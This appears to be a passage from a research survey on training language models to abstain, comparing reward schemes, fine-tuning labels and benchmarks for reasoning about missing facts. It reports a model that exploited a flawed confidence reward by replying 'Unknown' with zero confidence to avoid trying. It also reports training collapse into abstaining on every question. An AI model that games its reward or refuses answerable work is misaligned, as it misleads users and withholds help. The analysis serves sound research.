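A set of four charts would catch the most obvious shortcuts. The last three columns show the answers of models that each rely on one of them:

| Chart | Correct answer | Silence always means "unknown" | Silence always means "no" | "No" if the list is called complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of drug allergies, with penicillin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
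| Complete list of drug allergies, without penicillin | No | Unknown | No | No |
| Partial list of drug allergies, without penicillin | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Complete list of food allergies | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |

Each shortcut gives at least one wrong answer, so all three models would score zero on the full set, although two of them get three of the four charts right.

Benchmark designers could make such sets from existing material. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of their unanswerable questions by deleting the context from copies of answerable ones. Adding or removing a sentence about who compiled a list and what it covers would take a similar amount of editing. *CausalDS* reports missed and needless abstentions separately, and a test of this kind could do the same for over-closure and under-closure.

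## Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to abstain more often instead of prompting it to. They can train it on examples that contain "I don't know" or reward it for saying so, but both approaches require deciding when "I don't know" is the right response. Most methods base that decision on whether the model tends to get the question wrong.

### Labels made from the model's mistakes

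Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, described an early method:

1. The model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program compares each answer with the answer key.
3. The program writes out the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. The model trains on these examples.

The benefit didn't always carry over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On factual questions from subjects outside the training set, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 77.3 with this training and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse with this training, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1.

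Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, applied the same idea to predicting text. They added a special "I don't know" symbol to a model's vocabulary and continued its training on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next word was wrong, the training target moved some weight from the right word to the new symbol:

```
weight moved = ½ × (1 − probability of right word / probability of top word)
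```

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 40% and "France" 10%. The target then puts 37.5% of its weight on the symbol and 62.5% on "France".

On one set of factual questions, this raised the share of Mistral-7B's answers that were correct from 35.5% to 78.1%. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%, so the model also stopped answering many questions it used to get right. On another set, it answered no fewer questions correctly than before.

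### A separate reward for each outcome

Newer methods mostly use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common version samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The table shows how far each response is above or below the average in two groups of eight:

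| Response | Reward | 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.75 | −1.25 |

In the first group the average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. In the second group the average is +0.25, so "I don't know" is below average and becomes less likely. Training therefore favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones, without anyone having to label questions "I don't know" in advance. This matches the 50% confidence threshold for this scoring.

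Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models on one set of factual questions with these rewards and tested them on four. The table gives average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B when it could also read retrieved documents, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| "I don't know" labels from the model's mistakes | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
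| 1 for right, −1 for anything else | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

When the model received the same reward for abstaining as for an error, it almost stopped abstaining. The separate reward for abstaining removed more than half of the errors but lowered accuracy by about eight points compared with the two-outcome reward. The model therefore abstained on some questions it could have learned to answer.

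Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining, *r*, on multiple-choice medical questions. With 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering beats abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
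|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The zeros in the first row make sense. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and scores −0.5 on average, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing.

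Before this training, with "I don't know" as an option, Qwen got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. By the reward used in training, the trained model did better than this only at r = 0.3 and worse in the other three settings. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a response that the model never gives. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems before training, and rewards alone left its abstention rate at 0%. Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it first on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning it got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% and 34% for the model that never abstained, so errors fell by only eight points while correct answers fell by 31. Assigning the "I don't know" labels based on the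 model's own mistakes did worse still, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong, perhaps because these labels made up about 60% of the examples.

### Heavier penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty L for a wrong answer. They had first tried just telling 11 existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the penalty. Even at L = 100, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues later found that newer models responded more.

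The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one stage of training, but this later fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

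Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's errors on competition maths from 11.4% to 2.75%, while its abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. This required a separate model for each penalty. A single model trained on prompts that stated different penalties varied its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points.

A developer can also combine the separate models by starting with the most cautious one and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention. On the logic puzzles, this method got 88.1% right, compared with 84% for the model trained without a penalty, and took 2.2 queries on average.

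### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, a developer can train it to give an answer with a confidence *c* and let users apply their own threshold. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared rewards for doing this. One that worked well is:

```
right answer:  1 − (1 − c)²
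wrong answer:  −c²
```

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is 2pc − c². This is highest when c = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.43 if it states 95%. The reward therefore favours stating confidence accurately and, because p² rises with p, being right more often.

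Small changes can ruin the incentive. If both squared terms count double, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With p = 0.3 it earns −0.12, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Tan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to exploit this. The table shows its accuracy on questions about a set of documents, from which the researchers had removed two at random:

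| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Formula above | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared terms doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Accuracy on one set of maths problems fell to almost zero with the doubled terms. Late in training, models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might take that reply as a conclusion about the documents, but the model had learned to give it because giving up earned a higher reward than trying.

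It is not yet clear whether confidence rewards work better than separate rewards for abstaining. On maths problems, Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher than a confidence-trained model at every penalty above zero, but each of their models was trained for one particular penalty.

### Abstaining too much

Granite abstained on every medical question at r = 0.3, and the puzzle model abstained on every puzzle at L = 20. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can lead a model to abstain on everything, even when some questions are worth answering.

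Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L = 9 points, and abstaining scores 0. A model is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.5 points on average and answering a hard one loses 4.5, so the model should answer only the easy ones. But if it can't yet tell the two kinds apart, answering loses 2 points on average, and training makes it less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones.

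Developers usually add a term that holds the model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that in their setting this doesn't limit the damage. If *a* is the probability of answering, the push from the rewards and the pull back towards the original model both contain the factor a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but about 0.01 when a is 0.01, so both weaken as the probability of answering approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress to a developer monitoring it.

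The proof covers simplified models, and ordinary language models don't meet all of its conditions. In the experiments, though, within ten training steps a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model later resumed answering.

The comparison within groups can also cancel the intended penalty. Many versions divide each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth answers, the answer scores +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and give its confidence, then applying the threshold only when the model is in use.

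Excessive abstention may appear only when a model is tested on a new subject. Wei and colleagues tested their version of R-Tuning, which trained a model to say "I don't know" to any question it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of school maths problems and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with three rewards solved 84.6%, so poor transfer isn't inevitable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that abstention learned through fine-tuning often fails to carry over to new domains.

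### Abstaining too little

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, and as a side effect it makes models less likely to say "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect on problems with no definite answer in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

In one example, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. In the original problem, the set starts with 1, but the altered version leaves this out. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

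The researchers had a language model alter solvable problems in ways like this, and used the results to replace 10% of the training problems. "I don't know" earned a point on the altered problems and nothing on the others. The table shows how often two models abstained on unanswerable questions:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With altered problems | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | With altered problems |
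|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Altered competition problems | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |

Qwen's accuracy on solvable maths problems fell by up to seven percentage points. The gain on factual questions is striking because the training contained only maths. But all the answerable test questions were maths too, so these results don't show whether the models also started refusing ordinary factual questions. The labels were imperfect, since a manual check found that only about 87% of the alterations worked as intended.

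*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards the model for explaining what is missing from an unanswerable problem. Saying "I don't know" to such a problem earns 0.3, or 1 if the explanation is correct. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" loses a point, while a wrong answer carries no penalty. A model that recognises a problem as solvable but can't solve it therefore does better by guessing, so this reward trains the model to judge whether a problem is answerable but not to admit its own limits.

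### What the labels teach

These differences matter for missing facts, because a model may learn to abstain without learning what a gap in a source means. The case for thinking that this usually happens has three steps:

1. Most "I don't know" labels record that the model answered wrongly.
2. Such a label doesn't show whether the fact was false, unrecorded or merely forgotten.
3. So the training teaches when the model is unreliable, and doesn't teach when silence justifies "no".

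The first premise depends on the method:

| Method | When training favours "I don't know" or "unsure" |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | The model's answer didn't match the key |
| R-Tuning, version without a key | The model's ten answers to the question disagreed |
| Special "I don't know" symbol | The model's top prediction was wrong |
| Three separate rewards | The model's answers earn less on average than abstaining |
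| Jha and colleagues' random labels | By chance |
| Shi and colleagues, Liang and colleagues | The problem has no definite answer |

The premise roughly holds for R-Tuning, the special symbol and the three-reward methods. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) cites three studies that based their training data on whether the model could answer correctly. The premise is false for the methods in the last two rows, and the version of R-Tuning without an answer key records inconsistency, which often accompanies error but differs from it.

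To test the second premise, suppose a model is asked whether each of three patients is allergic to penicillin, and it gets all three wrong. The first chart has a complete allergy list without penicillin, so the correct answer is "no", but the model answers "yes". The second has a partial list without penicillin, so the correct answer is "unknown", but the model answers "no". The third lists penicillin, so the correct answer is "yes", but the model misses the entry and answers "no". A method that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" gives all three charts the same label, even though their correct answers differ. The main version of R-Tuning loses less of this information because it keeps the correct answer beside "I am unsure".

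The second premise doesn't apply to Shi and colleagues' labels, which do record that information is missing. But their altered problems typically lack a number or a condition, and that kind of gap never means "no". A model trained on these problems could learn the open-world assumption, that missing information always calls for "I don't know", which would lead to under-closure on the nurse's complete list.

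The conclusion still doesn't follow for models trained on outcomes, because they earn rewards for correct "no" answers as well. Such a model might learn to recognise complete sources simply because doing so pays. Whether it does pay depends on the answer key. Suppose 100 charts don't mention penicillin. Fifty have complete lists, and none of those patients is allergic. The other fifty have partial lists, and five of those patients are allergic. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the average rewards are:

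| What the model does | Key follows what the chart justifies | Key follows the patients' real allergies |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0.90 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Answers "no" only from complete lists | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the answer key is based on the charts, a model scores highest by checking whether each chart is complete. If the key is based on the patients' real allergies, the model scores higher by ignoring completeness as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 9, so training teaches over-closure. The two policies score the same at a penalty of 9, and checking scores higher above that.

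None of the experiments above tests this directly. The logic puzzles, maths problems and medical exam questions all have definite answers, so a model that abstains on them is responding to its own limits. Tan and colleagues' document questions come closer, since removing documents can remove the answer, but the answer key stayed the same. They don't settle whether, when the answer is missing, a model should be confident that the source has "not enough information" or guess at the fact with almost no confidence. A single confidence score doesn't show whether it refers to the source or the fact.

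Existing models provide some indirect evidence. Llama 4 Maverick followed ClosureBench's stated rules almost perfectly though the benchmark's designers did not train it, so something in its earlier training must have taught it to. But the small models tested in *When Absence Is Evidence* mostly treated a highlights digest as a complete list. Learning from outcomes can apparently teach a model to follow a stated closure rule, but there is less reason to expect it to teach a model to infer one. The argument correctly warns about what the labels contain, but its claim about what models can learn is too strong.

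### Training on matched cases

Data that taught the distinction directly would consist of matched cases like those in ClosureBench and CROWN-QA. The three-outcome reward would also need to change, because it gives "I don't know" the same 0 whether the source leaves the question open or the model simply can't work out the answer. One solution is to treat "unknown" as an answer that can be right or wrong, and keep a separate response for the model's own doubt:

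| Correct answer | "No" | "Unknown: the source doesn't settle it" | "I can't work it out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unknown | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With equal numbers of each case, a model that always answers "no" when the record doesn't mention something earns 0 on average, and so does one that always answers "unknown". Only a model that considers whether the record is complete earns more. Liang and colleagues' extra credit for identifying the missing information would fit well here. For a partial allergy list, the model would earn it by saying that the chart doesn't show whether the list is complete.

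Belardinelli and colleagues split ClosureBench's scenarios into training, development and test sets so that others could use them to develop models, but they report only tests of existing models.

The benchmark's template wording is a risk for training. When Bao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on solver-checked logic problems, the gains disappeared once they reworded the problems. A model trained on ClosureBench might similarly learn to spot the line that lists the complete predicates. The training set should therefore include sources that only imply their coverage, and complete lists that cover the wrong scope. A convincing test would use types of documents that weren't in the training set, such as ward handover notes or a pharmacy's dispensing log.
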